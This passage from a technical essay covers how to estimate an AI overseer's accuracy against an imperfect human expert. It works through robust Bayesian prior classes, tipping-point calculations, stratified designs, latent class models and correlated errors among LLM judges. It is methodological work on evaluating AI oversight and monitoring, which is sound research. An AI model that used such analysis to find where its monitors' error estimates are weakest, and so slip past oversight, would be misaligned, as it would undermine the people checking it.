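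The proportion Zhai and colleagues could not settle varied greatly by field. In mathematics, 36.8% of the answers in this group were wrong and only a few per cent were unresolved. In physics, engineering and the humanities, fewer than 30% were valid and roughly two-thirds to three-quarters were unresolved. For those fields the audit gives only a wide range for the error rate, so a narrow prior based on it would be misleading. Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to cross-check answers, which could inflate agreement between the corrected reference and an AI overseer.

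Most audits cover only items where something already seems wrong, so their error rates don't apply to the whole set. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 apparent model errors on three benchmarks, all on items where the model and the reference disagreed, and attributed 148 of them to the benchmark or the automatic grader. In the running example, an expert who is 90% accurate and an overseer who is 87.5% accurate disagree on 20% of the items, and the expert is wrong on 44% of those. A team that audited only the disagreements and took 44% as the expert's error rate would overestimate it by a factor of more than four.

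Flags can also be false alarms. In *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), an expert panel re-examined 462 questions flagged in a trial run of AI models and left 350 unchanged. It corrected the other 112, revising the reference answer in 78, but some of those revisions only clarified or completed the answer.

Writing a question with a unique answer is a different task from judging an AI's output, so none of these rates can serve directly as the mean of a prior for an oversight expert. But the audits do support a wide prior, because the rates run from about 3% to possibly above 20%, depending on difficulty and field. A team working on hard material has little basis for claiming to know its experts' error rate to within five points.

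### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

Few people who hire a specialist believe what a uniform prior implies about the expert, though given so much doubt, an analyst may prefer one to any of these sources. If the prevalence and the expert's sensitivity and specificity all have uniform priors from 0 to 1, there is a 50% probability that the expert is worse than chance, meaning that sensitivity and specificity add up to less than one. The probability that the expert is right on more than 90% of the items is under 4%.

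Restricting the expert to better-than-chance accuracy helps, but a vaguer prior on the expert still shifts the overseer's estimate in one direction. In the running example, widening the trusting analyst's prior on the expert from 90%–100% to 80%–100% raises the limiting median for the overseer from 83.5% to 88.7%, because the wider prior also has a lower mean. Joseph and colleagues saw the same effect when they widened their priors on specificity, and it will occur whenever the best guess for the expert is close to 100%.

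At the other extreme, Dendukuri and colleagues write in their 2004 paper that with uniform priors on all five unknowns, very little can be said about the prevalence even with an infinite sample. To learn how far the conclusion depends on such choices, an analyst has to vary the prior systematically rather than try just one vague alternative.

### Which bad priors the data can expose

An analyst can check a prior on the accuracies by comparing the verdicts it predicts with the observed verdicts. In the running example, a prior that puts the expert's accuracy near 70% fails this check, because with 400 items the observed agreement rate is five standard errors above the highest rate possible at that accuracy.

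A prior that puts the expert's accuracy near 99% easily passes a check against the agreement rate, because an overseer who is 80.6% accurate would produce the same agreement. It would pass just as easily if the expert's true accuracy were 85%. With only one expert, then, an analyst can learn from the agreement rate that they trusted the expert too little, but not that they trusted the expert too much. Given the audits, trusting the expert too much seems the more likely mistake.

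A second expert reveals some overconfidence in the prior. If the two experts disagree on 18% of the items, a prior that puts both near 99% accuracy is wrong. But a prior that is only a few points too high can still fit the data if it also understates the correlation between the experts' errors.

Researchers can also run this check before the experiment. Joseph and colleagues mention elicitation methods based on the predictive distribution, which is the prior's forecast of the observable data. Specialists may know little about their colleagues' sensitivity, but they have often seen how frequently two colleagues disagree. If a panel expects two experts to disagree on one item in five and also claims that each expert is 95% accurate, its answers contradict each other, because two such experts can disagree on at most one item in ten.

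## Sensitivity analysis over priors on expert accuracy

A sensitivity analysis measures how much the conclusions about the overseer change with the prior on the expert. The simplest version compares a few complete priors, and the most cautious version uses no prior on how the errors divide between the judges. Suppose the team in the running example, with its 80% agreement, wants to know whether the overseer is at least 85% accurate.

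### A few named priors

The analyst writes down several priors on the expert that informed people might hold, fits the same model with each, and puts the posteriors side by side. The prior on the overseer stays the same throughout, so any difference in the results comes from the expert. With unlimited items and a uniform prior for the overseer from 50% to 100%, the results are:

| Prior on the expert's accuracy | Overseer's median accuracy | 95% interval | Probability that the overseer is at least 85% accurate |
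|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: exactly 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0% |
| Trusting: uniform, 90% to 100% | 83.5% | 80.2% to 87.3% | 31% |
| Vague: uniform, 50% to 100% | 88.7% | 80.4% to 99.4% | 70% |
| Track record: 45 of 50 known answers right | 88.7% | 83.0% to 98.3% | 86% |
| Skeptical: uniform, 80% to 90% | 93.3% | 87.8% to 99.6% | 100% |

The vague prior and the prior based on the expert's track record give the same median but different probabilities that the overseer is at least 85% accurate. The overseer's accuracy is below 85% only if the expert is nearly perfect, which is unlikely given the expert's record of five errors in 50 items.

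Joseph et al. object that a list of scenarios doesn't tell anyone how to combine them. They are right, but combining them requires a probability for each scenario, and the data barely change those probabilities. The colleague who began with equal probabilities for the trusting and skeptical priors ended with 44% and 56%. Weighting the two rows by these probabilities gives the claim a probability of 70%. The vague analyst's answer is the same because the two ranges together evenly cover all the expert accuracies that fit the data.

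The combined figure is useful to someone who must act and can defend the weights. But it doesn't show that one analyst gives the claim 31% and the other 100%, so the separate rows are more informative for readers who disagree about the expert.

### The tipping point

An analyst can also start from the conclusion and work backwards to the expert accuracy at which it changes. If t is the accuracy that the team wants the overseer to reach, rearranging the agreement equation gives the tipping point:

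e* = ½ + (2 × agreement − 1) / [2(2t − 1)]

With 80% agreement and a target overseer accuracy of 85%, the tipping point is ½ + 0.6/1.4, or 92.9%. The overseer is at least 85% accurate only if the expert is no more than 92.9% accurate. The tipping point falls to 87.5% for a target of 90% and to 83.3% for a target of 95%.

Readers then need an opinion about only one number, and they don't have to express it as a distribution. The tipping point is also identified, because it depends only on the agreement rate and the chosen target. Its 95% interval runs from 87.3% to 98.5% with 400 items and from 92.3% to 93.4% with 40,000. Collecting more items therefore makes the estimate of the tipping point more precise, but it doesn't show whether the expert's accuracy is above or below it.

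The figure of 92.9% depends on independent errors. If the overseer repeats a share r of the expert's errors, the relation between agreement and accuracy becomes

o = agreement + (1 − e)(1 − 2r)

and the tipping point moves:

| Share of the expert's errors that the overseer repeats | Highest expert accuracy at which the overseer reaches 85% |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| 15% (independent errors) | 92.9% |
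| 25% | 90.0% |
| 35% | 83.3% |
| 50% or more | None |

In the last row, the overseer's accuracy can't exceed the agreement rate, so assuming a less accurate expert can't make the claim hold. A team whose overseer and expert both used the same AI model should look at the whole table, because a modest amount of shared error moves the tipping point by several percentage points.

### Every conditional prior at once

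*Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2021) replaces the single prior with a large class of priors. They all share one prior for the identified part, here the agreement rate, because enough data will outweigh that prior. For the remaining parameters, the class includes every conditional prior that stays inside the identification region. One such prior puts all its probability on the expert being perfect, whatever the agreement rate, while another puts it all on the overseer being perfect, so that every disagreement is the expert's error.

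Nobody could update infinitely many priors one at a time. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the analyst needs only the posterior of the identified part:

1. Draw many agreement rates from their posterior.
2. For each draw, calculate the lowest and highest overseer accuracy that fit it. In the running example, these are the agreement rate itself and 100%.
3. Average the lowest values, then average the highest values. The two averages are the smallest and largest posterior means that any prior in the class can produce.
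4. Find the shortest interval that contains the whole region in 95% of the draws. This is the robust credible region, and every posterior in the class gives it a probability of at least 95%.

With 400 items, the posterior mean for the overseer's accuracy can range from 80% to 100% depending on the prior, and the robust region runs from 76.7% to 100%. With unlimited items, both ranges are 80% to 100%. If the team knows that the expert is at least 90% accurate, the range of posterior means narrows to 80% to 87.5%. The robust region then narrows to about 76% to 92% with 400 items, and to 80% to 87.5% with unlimited items.

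The same draws give the lowest and highest probability that a claim can have under any prior in the class. The lowest is the share of draws in which the claim is true across the whole region, and the highest is the share in which it is true somewhere in the region. With 400 items and an expert assumed only to be better than chance, the probability that the overseer is at least 75% accurate is between 99.4% and 100%. That claim therefore holds under any of these priors, as long as the errors are independent. The probability that the overseer is at least 85% accurate ranges from 0.6% to 100%, depending on the prior.

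Giacomini and Kitagawa also show that the range of means converges to the identification region as the sample grows, if the region has no gaps. Under further regularity conditions, the robust region contains the true identification region at the stated rate in repeated samples. These results remove the large-sample disagreement with frequentist methods described earlier.

### Probabilities about the region itself

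Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, do without a prior on the target altogether. They argue that the data reveal only that the true value lies somewhere in the region, so the region should be the object of study. Their method also starts from the posterior of the identified part. The analyst works out the region for each draw and counts how often a statement about it is true. With 400 items, the running example gives:

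| Question about the accuracies that fit the agreement rate | Posterior probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is 78% one of them? | 16% |
| Is 85% one of them? | 99.4% |
| Are all of them at least 75%? | 99.4% |
| Are all of them at least 85%? | 0.6% |
| Is any of them at least 85%? | 100% |

Several of these figures equal the lowest and highest probabilities from the previous method but have a different meaning. In Giacomini and Kitagawa's method, 0.6% is the smallest probability that any prior in the class gives to the overseer being at least 85% accurate. In Kline and Tamer's, it is the probability that every accuracy in the region is at least 85%. Kline and Tamer specify no prior for the overseer's own accuracy, so their method gives no probability for it, but they note that a prior on the identified part implies a prior on the region.

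As items accumulate, the probability of a statement about the region approaches one if the statement is true and zero if it is false, except for statements exactly on the boundary. The trusting and skeptical analysts would therefore eventually agree on all the other rows of such a table, provided that neither imposed a limit on the expert's accuracy. A team still needs a prior to calculate the probability that its overseer is good enough to deploy.

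*Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* bounds the region from inside as well as outside. With 400 items, there is a 95% probability that the region includes every accuracy from 83.9% to 100% and nothing below 76.1%. The accuracies within the inner bound would probably remain possible even if the team collected many more items of the same kind.

### How much precision the prior supplied

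Comparing a standard credible interval with a robust one shows how much of the apparent precision came from the conditional prior. Giacomini and Kitagawa propose the measure

prior's contribution = 1 − (width of standard interval / width of robust region)

For the vague prior in the running example, the limiting 95% interval is 19 points wide and the robust region is 20, so the contribution is about 5%. For the trusting prior, the interval is 7.1 points wide and the contribution is 64%. Nearly all of this comes from assuming that the expert is at least 90% accurate, which alone narrows the region from 20 points to 7.5. Spreading the probability evenly within that range removes less than half a point more.

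The prior can matter even when its measured contribution is small. The vague prior's 95% interval covers almost the whole robust region, so their widths can't differ much. At the 68% level, the vague prior's interval runs from 82.6% to 96.1% while the robust region still runs from 80% to 100%, so the prior's contribution rises to 32%. The measure also doesn't detect shifts in an interval's position that leave its width unchanged.

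Read and Zhu (2026), in *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*, make this comparison for the world oil market. Their model uses monthly data from 1971 to 2015 on economic activity, oil production and the price of oil. It attributes unexpected movements in these series to shocks in overall demand, oil-specific demand and oil supply. The data show how the three series move together but not how to divide the movements among the shocks, much as the rate at which two judges agree doesn't show how many errors each made. Assumptions about the direction and size of some effects, and about what happened in particular months, narrow the possible divisions. The model places a uniform conditional prior over those that remain.

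The robust 68% intervals for the effects of supply shocks were close to the standard ones, so the conditional prior had little influence there. It had more influence on the estimated effect of demand shocks on oil prices, but the robust intervals still tended to exclude zero in the same cases as the standard ones, so the direction of the effects did not depend on the prior.

This result is encouraging, but it depends on assumptions that fit the data poorly. The posterior probability that any division of the movements satisfies all of them was only about 26%. The same check can be used in an oversight experiment. With 400 items, if a team assumed that its expert was at most 78% accurate, the region would be empty in about 84% of the posterior draws, and a robust interval based on the remaining draws would deserve little trust.

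Read and Zhu also had to approximate the endpoints of each region by random search, using about 23,000 draws for every draw of the identified part. A search with too few draws misses the extremes, which makes the region look narrower and the results more robust than they are. In the running example a formula gives the endpoints, but an analyst who searches for them in a larger latent class model should check that they stop changing as the number of draws increases.

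Robust intervals can also show that the data support very little. In Giacomini and Kitagawa's study of monetary policy, every reported 90% robust region included zero. Assumptions about the signs of effects did little on their own to narrow the possibilities, so the standard Bayesian results under those assumptions came largely from the conditional prior.

### Excluding priors that nobody holds

A range from 80% to 100% is too wide for most purposes, and its upper end requires certainty that the overseer never makes a mistake. Critics can fairly ask why such a prior should count. Giacomini and Kitagawa explicitly take no position on whether people should hold one prior or many. Their range measures what the data and the stated assumptions establish without the conditional prior, and using it doesn't require finding every prior in the class plausible. A team that knows more about its experts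 can use a smaller class. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reviews several ways to define one.

**Contamination** starts from a benchmark prior and replaces a small part of it with an arbitrary distribution. Suppose the team gives the vague prior's conditional distribution 90% of the weight and lets the other 10% go to any distribution. The overseer's posterior mean accuracy is between 88.2% and 90.2%, and the probability that this accuracy is at least 85% is between 63% and 73%.

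The open 10% of the prior must keep the same distribution for the agreement rate as the rest. Otherwise, it could put all its weight on exactly the rate the team observed. Updating would then raise that weight from 10% to about 68% with 400 items and 96% with 40,000, so the 10% limit would do little to restrict its influence.

Averaging combines a model that identifies the overseer's accuracy with one that doesn't. If the team assigns a probability of one half to a perfect expert and allows any prior conditional on an imperfect expert, the mean estimate of the overseer's accuracy is between 80% and 90%. The two models remain equally probable given the data as long as they have the same prior on the agreement rate.

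**A neighborhood** includes every prior within a chosen distance of the benchmark. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of two densities. Its units are hard to interpret, so a team might choose the radius by deciding which named priors to include. In the limit, the trusting analyst's posterior is 0.83 from the vague one and the skeptical analyst's is 0.57. A radius of 0.1 excludes both, and the claim's probability then ranges from 48% to 89%. With a radius large enough to include the trusting analyst, it ranges from 9% to 100%.

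| Class of priors | Probability that the overseer is at least 85% accurate |
|---|---|
| Vague prior alone | 70% |
| Vague prior, 10% contamination | 63% to 73% |
| Neighborhood of the vague prior, radius 0.1 | 48% to 89% |
| Half perfect expert, half every conditional prior | 0% to 50% |
| Every conditional prior with an expert at least 90% accurate | 0% to 100% |
| Every conditional prior | 0% to 100% |

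The ranges in the first three rows look reassuringly narrow only because their classes of priors are built around the vague prior. Contaminating the trusting prior instead would give a range of 28% to 38%. The choice of benchmark prior therefore needs as much evidence as the choice of a single prior would.

The review also describes classes of priors that fix the prior for each unknown separately but leave open how the unknowns depend on one another. With unlimited items, this restriction would not narrow the range in the running example at all, though it sounds strong. Pairs of accuracies that give almost exactly 80% agreement have so little prior probability that an analyst could redistribute that probability along the whole curve and adjust the rest of the prior to keep each unknown's prior the same.

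*Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (Liao, 2024) places a prior only on how badly one assumption fails. In its main example, the assumption is that nobody does the opposite of what an incentive encourages, and the analyst sets a prior on how common people who do the opposite are. For each possible size of the failure, the analyst finds the lowest and highest values of the target, then averages each bound over the prior.

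This approach suits a team that worries about shared errors. Suppose the team knows that the expert is at least 90% accurate and thinks the overseer is equally likely to repeat a quarter or three-quarters of the expert's errors. If the expert and overseer agree on 80% of items, the overseer's accuracy is between 80% and 85% if it repeats a quarter of the errors, and between 75% and 80% if it repeats three-quarters. The posterior mean of the overseer's accuracy is therefore between 77.5% and 82.5%. The team does not have to choose a distribution for the expert's accuracy, but its belief about shared errors affects the answer no matter how many items it collects.

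### Choosing the priors after seeing the results

An analyst who already knows the agreement rate can choose the class of priors to fit the desired conclusion. Most readers would find an upper limit of either 95% or 92% on expert accuracy reasonable. With a limit of 95%, the overseer's accuracy could be as low as 83.3%, which leaves a claim of at least 85% in doubt. With a limit of 92%, the minimum rises to 85.7%, and every prior in the class supports the claim.

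The team should fix the class of priors, the target accuracy and the interval's level before comparing the overseer's verdicts with the expert's. It should also write down the evidence for each limit of the class, such as the expert's record on items with known answers. The team can add another plausible prior later if it marks it as a later addition. If the verdicts are incompatible with every prior in the class, the team has to widen the class and explain why.

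Choosing the class of priors early prevents this kind of selection, but a team can still choose a bad class. The tipping point and the range over every conditional prior help because neither requires the team to decide which expert accuracies are plausible. A reader who considers a limit of 92% too low can compare it with the tipping point of 92.9% and see that the conclusion depends on the limit.

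### Decisions when the priors disagree

Suppose a team is deciding whether the new overseer should replace a review process that is 85% accurate, and that it values each percentage point of accuracy equally. With a single prior, the team can decide by comparing the overseer's mean accuracy with 85%. That mean is 89.2% under the vague prior, which favors replacing the process, and 83.6% under the trusting prior, which favors keeping it. With a class of priors, the team also needs a rule for choosing when the priors favor different options.

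One rule is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. If the overseer's accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%, switching could lose five points, so the team keeps the old process. Another rule is to minimize the largest regret, which is the difference between the result of an action and the best result available. Under this rule the team switches to the new overseer, because switching could lose five points but not switching could forgo 15. If the expert is at least 90% accurate, the overseer's accuracy is at most 87.5%. The largest regret from not switching then falls to 2.5 points, and the team keeps the old process under this rule too.

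In a real sample, the agreement rate is uncertain too. Giacomini and colleagues show that an analyst who allows every conditional prior can find each action's worst loss in the region for each posterior draw, average these losses over the draws, and choose the action with the lowest average. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) applies both rules to a central bank's choice of interest rate path when the data only partially identify the effects of its policy.

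Kitagawa and Martinalli also find that a good decision can require less identification than a full estimate, because some unknowns don't affect which action is best. This also applies to choosing between the two overseers compared earlier, who agree with the same expert on 80% and 74% of the items. If the errors are independent, the first is 6 to 10 points more accurate. If the extra cost of using the first equals the value of 5 points of accuracy, the team should choose it whatever it believes about the expert. If the extra cost equals the value of 8 points, the team should choose the first only if the expert is less than 87.5% accurate.

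Under the worst-case rule, a team that plans its response to every possible result before seeing the data can reach the opposite decision from one that waits for the data and then guards against the worst posterior. This conflict doesn't arise with a single prior. In an example from *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026), a policy's effect in a study is either −2 or 2, with equal probability. Its effect on the target population is within one point of the study effect and is assumed to be zero on average. The data indicate the correct study effect with a known probability, say 90%.

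Before the result is known, always approving the policy has a worst-case expected loss of zero, the same as always rejecting it. But if the analyst takes the worst case separately after each result, the average loss from approving is 0.8, so rejecting looks better. The worst-case prior has possible effects of −3 and 3 after an unfavorable result, but a different prior, with possible effects of −1 and 1, is the worst case after a favorable one. Combining parts of these two priors violates the assumption that the average effect is zero.

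Lim proves that deciding after seeing the data is consistent with the original class only if the analyst can choose the conditional prior separately for each value of the identified part. Giacomini and Kitagawa's full class meets this condition, as does a rule that the expert is at least 90% accurate whatever the agreement rate. The condition fails for a rule that the expert's accuracy averages 90% across all the agreement rates the team might have seen, because that rule links the prior at one agreement rate to the priors at others. Lim recommends choosing the plan in advance in such cases, although the team may prefer a different plan once it has the data.

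## What extra labels, strata and assumptions buy

A team that doesn't want its conclusion to depend on a prior can divide the items into groups, add judges, or have the expert judge items with known answers. Each change replaces the prior with an assumption, and the model may give a narrow interval even if that assumption is false.

### Two groups of items

In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two judges can be enough if the items fall into two groups with different prevalences. They assumed that each judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, and that the judges' errors are independent within each group. Each group provides three free frequencies, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences.

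Hanada and Futami restate the design as six equations, three for each group. In a group with prevalence π, they are

P(overseer flags) = (1 − Sp₁) + (Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1) · π

P(expert flags) = (1 − Sp₂) + (Se₂ + Sp₂ − 1) · π

P(both flag) = π · Se₁ · Se₂ + (1 − π) · (1 − Sp₁) · (1 − Sp₂)

In the earlier example, 20% of the 1,000 outputs are flawed. The overseer flags 24% of all the outputs, the expert flags 10%, and both flag 8%. Suppose there is a second group in which half the outputs are flawed. The overseer flags 45% of this group, the expert flags 25%, and both flag 20%. The team sees only these six flag rates.

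From the first group to the second, the overseer's flag rate rises by 0.21 and the expert's by 0.15. By the first two equations, each rise equals the judge's margin over chance (Se + Sp − 1) times D, the difference in prevalence. The team also needs the covariance of the two verdicts in each group, which is P(both flag) minus the product of the two flag rates. The covariances are 0.056 and 0.0875. Dividing each by 0.21 × 0.15 cancels the judges' margins and leaves two numbers, k₀ = 1.78 and k₁ = 2.78, that depend only on the prevalences. If the judges are better than chance, solving for D gives

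D = 1 / √(1 + 2(k₀ + k₁) + (k₁ − k₀)²) = 0.30

The overseer's margin is therefore 0.21/0.30 = 0.70, and the expert's is 0.15/0.30 = 0.50. Solving the remaining equations recovers every value used in the example, including the overseer's specificity of 90%, without any prior.

Hanada and Futami form their groups by applying a preset threshold to an AI model's scores. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, as long as prevalence differs between the groups. An oversight team could similarly divide outputs by task or by an automated monitor's suspicion score. No such split would help in the running example with two answers per question, because the random order of the answers makes prevalence 50% in every group.

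The weakest assumption is that error rates are equal across groups. A group with more flaws often contains harder tasks, on which experts miss more flaws. Splitting by a monitor's score can have the opposite effect, with experts missing fewer flaws in the high-scoring group because the flaws there may be more obvious.

Suppose the expert catches 50% of the flaws in the first group but only 40% in the second, and nothing else changes. The expert then flags 20% of the second group, and both judges flag 16%. The six equations still have an exact solution, but it puts the overseer's specificity at 97% instead of 90% and the expert's sensitivity at 37%, which is lower than in either group. A test of fit cannot detect this error, because the six estimates reproduce the six frequencies exactly.

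If the overseer's sensitivity also falls in the second group, from 80% to 70%, the solution gives the expert a specificity of 103%. The team can tell from this impossible value that something is wrong, unless the software restricts estimates to between 0% and 100% and returns a figure near 100%. Sampling error can also produce impossible values, so in a small sample they don't prove that the error rates differ between groups. A third group would add three frequencies and only one unknown, leaving two frequencies for testing the assumption that the error rates are the same in every group.

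### When the groups barely differ

The solution divides by the difference in prevalence, so it becomes unstable when that difference is small. If 20% of outputs in one group and 25% in the other are flawed, the expert's flag rate is only 2.5 percentage points higher in the second group. With 1,000 outputs in each group, the standard error of that 2.5-point gap is 1.4 points.

The next table applies the usual large-sample approximation to the same two judges, again with 1,000 outputs per group. Its third column shows how many known flaws the expert would have to judge to give an equally precise estimate of their sensitivity.

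| Flawed outputs in the two groups | Standard error, expert's sensitivity | Equivalent number of known flaws | Standard error, overseer's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 50% | 4 points | 153 | 2.7 points |
| 20% and 30% | 12 points | 19 | 5.3 points |
| 20% and 25% | 23 points | 5 | 9.3 points |
| 20% and 22% | 58 points | fewer than 1 | 21 points |

All four designs are identified. But even without strata, the first group's frequencies limit the overseer's specificity to between 82.2% and 100%. A standard error of 9.3 points hardly narrows that range, so the prior still largely determines the estimate. If the prior on the expert's sensitivity is equivalent to 20 imagined flaws, it carries more than four times as much information as the 2,000 outputs in the third row.

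This is near-identification. Enough items would eventually overcome the prior, which no number of items can do with a single group, but the number needed can be unrealistic. Getting the standard error of the overseer's specificity down to 2 points takes about 1,800 outputs per group in the first row and about 22,000 in the third. Hanada and Futami warn that restricting the estimates to possible values does not solve this problem.

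*The utility of prior information and stratification for parameter estimation* (Gustafson, 2005) addresses the choice between strata and prior information when there are two screening tests and no perfect reference. Dendukuri and colleagues credit Gustafson with the conclusion that non-identifiable models with a little substantive prior information often outperform simpler identifiable ones. The results in the table are consistent with this. Unless the groups differ greatly, a team can learn as much about its expert from a few dozen known flaws as from 2,000 outputs in two strata. Using known flaws assumes that they are as hard to find as natural ones, and using strata assumes that flaws are equally hard to find in both groups.

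### Giving an assumption some probability

As in the earlier example of a possibly perfect expert, a team can give an identifying assumption a prior probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* uses the root-mean-square error with unlimited data to measure whether this helps. The table below compares this approach with that of an analyst who gives the assumption no probability. "Justified" means the assumption holds as often as the prior implies, and "unjustified" means it never holds.

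| Target | Assumption that may hold | Change in error if justified | Change in error if unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV prevalence when some test results are missing | Results are missing at random | −16% | +12% |
| Average effect of an exposure on two kinds of people | Their proportions are known, or the effect is the same for both | −3.5% | +1.9% |
| Difference between two groups in an imperfectly measured outcome | The measurement is perfect | −25% | +45% |
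| Average effect of an imperfectly measured exposure | The measurement is perfect, or the effect is the same for both kinds of people | −40% | +31% |

The third example applies directly to comparing the flaw rates of two AI systems using one expert's labels. The analyst believes that the expert's sensitivity and specificity are both above 85%, and assigns a probability of one half to both being exactly 100%. If the expert is imperfect, no number of labeled items can lower the probability that the expert is perfect below 41.6%. The analyst therefore keeps giving substantial weight to an estimate that treats every label as correct.

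The data can also appear to support an assumption they can't test. In the HIV example, 36 of 787 results were missing, and the probability that they were missing at random rose from 50% to 79%. It rose because the two priors implied different numbers of missing results, not because anyone had learned anything about the results themselves.

### Adding a third judge

A third judge lets us replace the prior with the assumption that all three judges' errors are independent. Dendukuri and colleagues calculated how many people a study would need to measure a new test's sensitivity using one or two established tests. Here, the new test corresponds to the overseer and the established tests to experts. They used uniform priors for the prevalence and the new test.

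| Established tests | For 95% intervals averaging 10 points wide | For 10-point intervals with an average probability of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One, with sensitivity and specificity of 60% to 80% | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| One, with sensitivity and specificity of 85% to 95% | 31,002 | No number is enough |
| Both, independent errors | 2,120 | 4,777 |
| Both, correlated errors | Close to 10,000 | Approaching infinity |

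A mediocre second expert therefore helps a great deal if the experts' errors are independent. If they are correlated, much of that benefit disappears.

Knowing the prevalence can be nearly as useful as having a third judge. When Dendukuri and colleagues replaced the uniform prior on prevalence with one centered on 70%, three independent tests needed 416 people and two needed 440. At the higher prevalence, more of the people were infected, and only infected people provide information about sensitivity. Dendukuri and colleagues recommend evaluating a test on a group whose prevalence is well known.

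Adding a third test does not always make a study practical. A study of a genetic test for whether tuberculosis cases belong to the same recent outbreak needed 17,300 cases even with three tests, because the accuracy of the two established tests was so uncertain.

### When the latent class is not the truth

A latent class model finds two classes that explain how the judges' verdicts vary together. Nothing in the calculation ensures that these classes are "flawed" and "sound". The toxicity data from Chen and colleagues make it possible to check, because they give the frequency of every combination of the three AI models' verdicts on the 1,000 adjudicated items. Solving the three-judge model for those frequencies gives:

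| | Latent class model | Adjudicated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic items | 51% | 65% |
| GPT-4: sensitivity, specificity | 97%, 87% | 80%, 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo: sensitivity, specificity | 87%, 92% | 66%, 85% |
| Claude-2: sensitivity, specificity | 43%, 89% | 35%, 86% |

The latent class model reproduces all eight frequencies exactly, and every estimate is a possible value. But it estimates GPT-4's accuracy at 92%, compared with 82% according to the adjudicated labels. The figures differ because GPT-4 and the other two models share errors, as described earlier. All three missed the same 92 or so toxic items, while the fitted latent class model implies only one or two such items.

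The adjudicated labels may also contain errors, but only a very large number of them could explain this gap. An oversight team that used these three models as independent judges would see no sign of a problem in the fit, and its intervals would narrow around the wrong values as it added items.

Asking one AI model the same question several times is an even weaker substitute for independent judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tests this with 52,500 verdicts from seven models, ten per item under each of three prompts. The task was to judge whether an answer was correct. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, N verdicts are worth only

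N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Even unlimited repetition would be worth only 1/ρ, which is less than two.

A latent class model that assumes independence wrongly counts this consistency as accuracy. It treats a judge model accepting an answer ten times out of ten like unanimous agreement among ten separate judges. Its two classes therefore separate the answers that the judge model consistently accepts from those it consistently rejects. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, the 95% interval for the rate of accepting wrong answers did not contain the rate measured with human labels.

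The paper's remedy is a beta-binomial model, which gives each item its own probability of a positive verdict, drawn from a Beta distribution that depends on the item's true class. This adds one unknown for the correlation, so the model generally needs at least five verdicts per item to be identified, instead of three. On the balanced set, the new intervals contained the measured rate in 90% of cases. They were 53 points wide on average, compared with 4 points before, because most of the earlier precision had come from the false assumption of independence.

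The error rates are again only weakly identified when the correlation is high. In simulations with 250 items, ten verdicts each and a correlation of 0.9, the beta-binomial model underestimated the sum of the two error rates, which was 25%, by about 19 percentage points. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 36% of the time.

The beta-binomial model also assumes that the AI model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. This was false in seven of the 42 combinations, all on harder questions with no reference answer in the prompt. The fitted classes then tended to be reversed, so the answers the beta-binomial model rated most likely to be correct were more often wrong.

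### Many labels on a few items

A team could have ten experts judge the same small subset of 50 items and treat the majority verdict as the truth. If each expert errs on 10% of items and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.1%. But if some items are harder for everyone, so that the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3 under the beta-binomial model, the majority is wrong on about 5.6%, which is more than half the error rate of a single expert.

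Fifty items also give an imprecise estimate of the overseer's accuracy. If the overseer is 87.5% accurate, the standard error on 50 items is 4.7 percentage points. Adding experts per item would make the reference answers more reliable, but reducing this sampling error requires more items.

### Items with known answers

When the team knows the true answers to some items, it can compare each verdict with the truth and doesn't have to assume that judges' errors are independent. It must still assume that judges perform equally well on these items and on the rest. That assumption is most likely to hold if the items are a random sample from the experiment itself, provided someone can establish their true status.

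Knowing even a few of the answers can improve prevalence estimates. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, revealing the human labels for 10% of the items cut the average error in estimated prevalence from 12.2 to 2.7 points in the 35 combinations where the models were better than chance. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the revealed items had nearly the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as the full set, which a random sample would not guarantee. The labels did not help the model identify which of the other items were correct.

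Counting each labelled item several times in the likelihood does not add information. In the paper, this narrowed the intervals for prevalence from 29 to 17 points but did not make the estimates more accurate.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows how the number of known answers limits precision. An AI judge accepts a share q of a system's answers, and the team wants the share π that is actually correct. Here a positive verdict means "correct", so

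π = (q − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the team estimates q from M verdicts, sensitivity from n₁ correct answers and specificity from n₀ wrong ones. The variance of the estimate of π is then approximately

[q(1 − q)/M + π² · Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − π)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Collecting more AI verdicts shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the known answers, and all three are larger when the judge is only slightly better than chance.

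The paper compares this approach with having people check a random sample of answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using an AI judge saved human labels in only six of 56 judge-system pairings. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, it was right 84% of the time, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was usually correct, so a judge could score well by accepting most of its answers without being good at spotting the wrong ones.

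These calculations assume the human labels are correct. The paper's extension to imperfect human verification requires human error rates from outside the experiment. That brings back the original problem, because even a small error in the expert's assumed specificity can greatly change the estimate of the overseer's sensitivity, as the example of 1,000 outputs showed.

### Bounds from minimum accuracy

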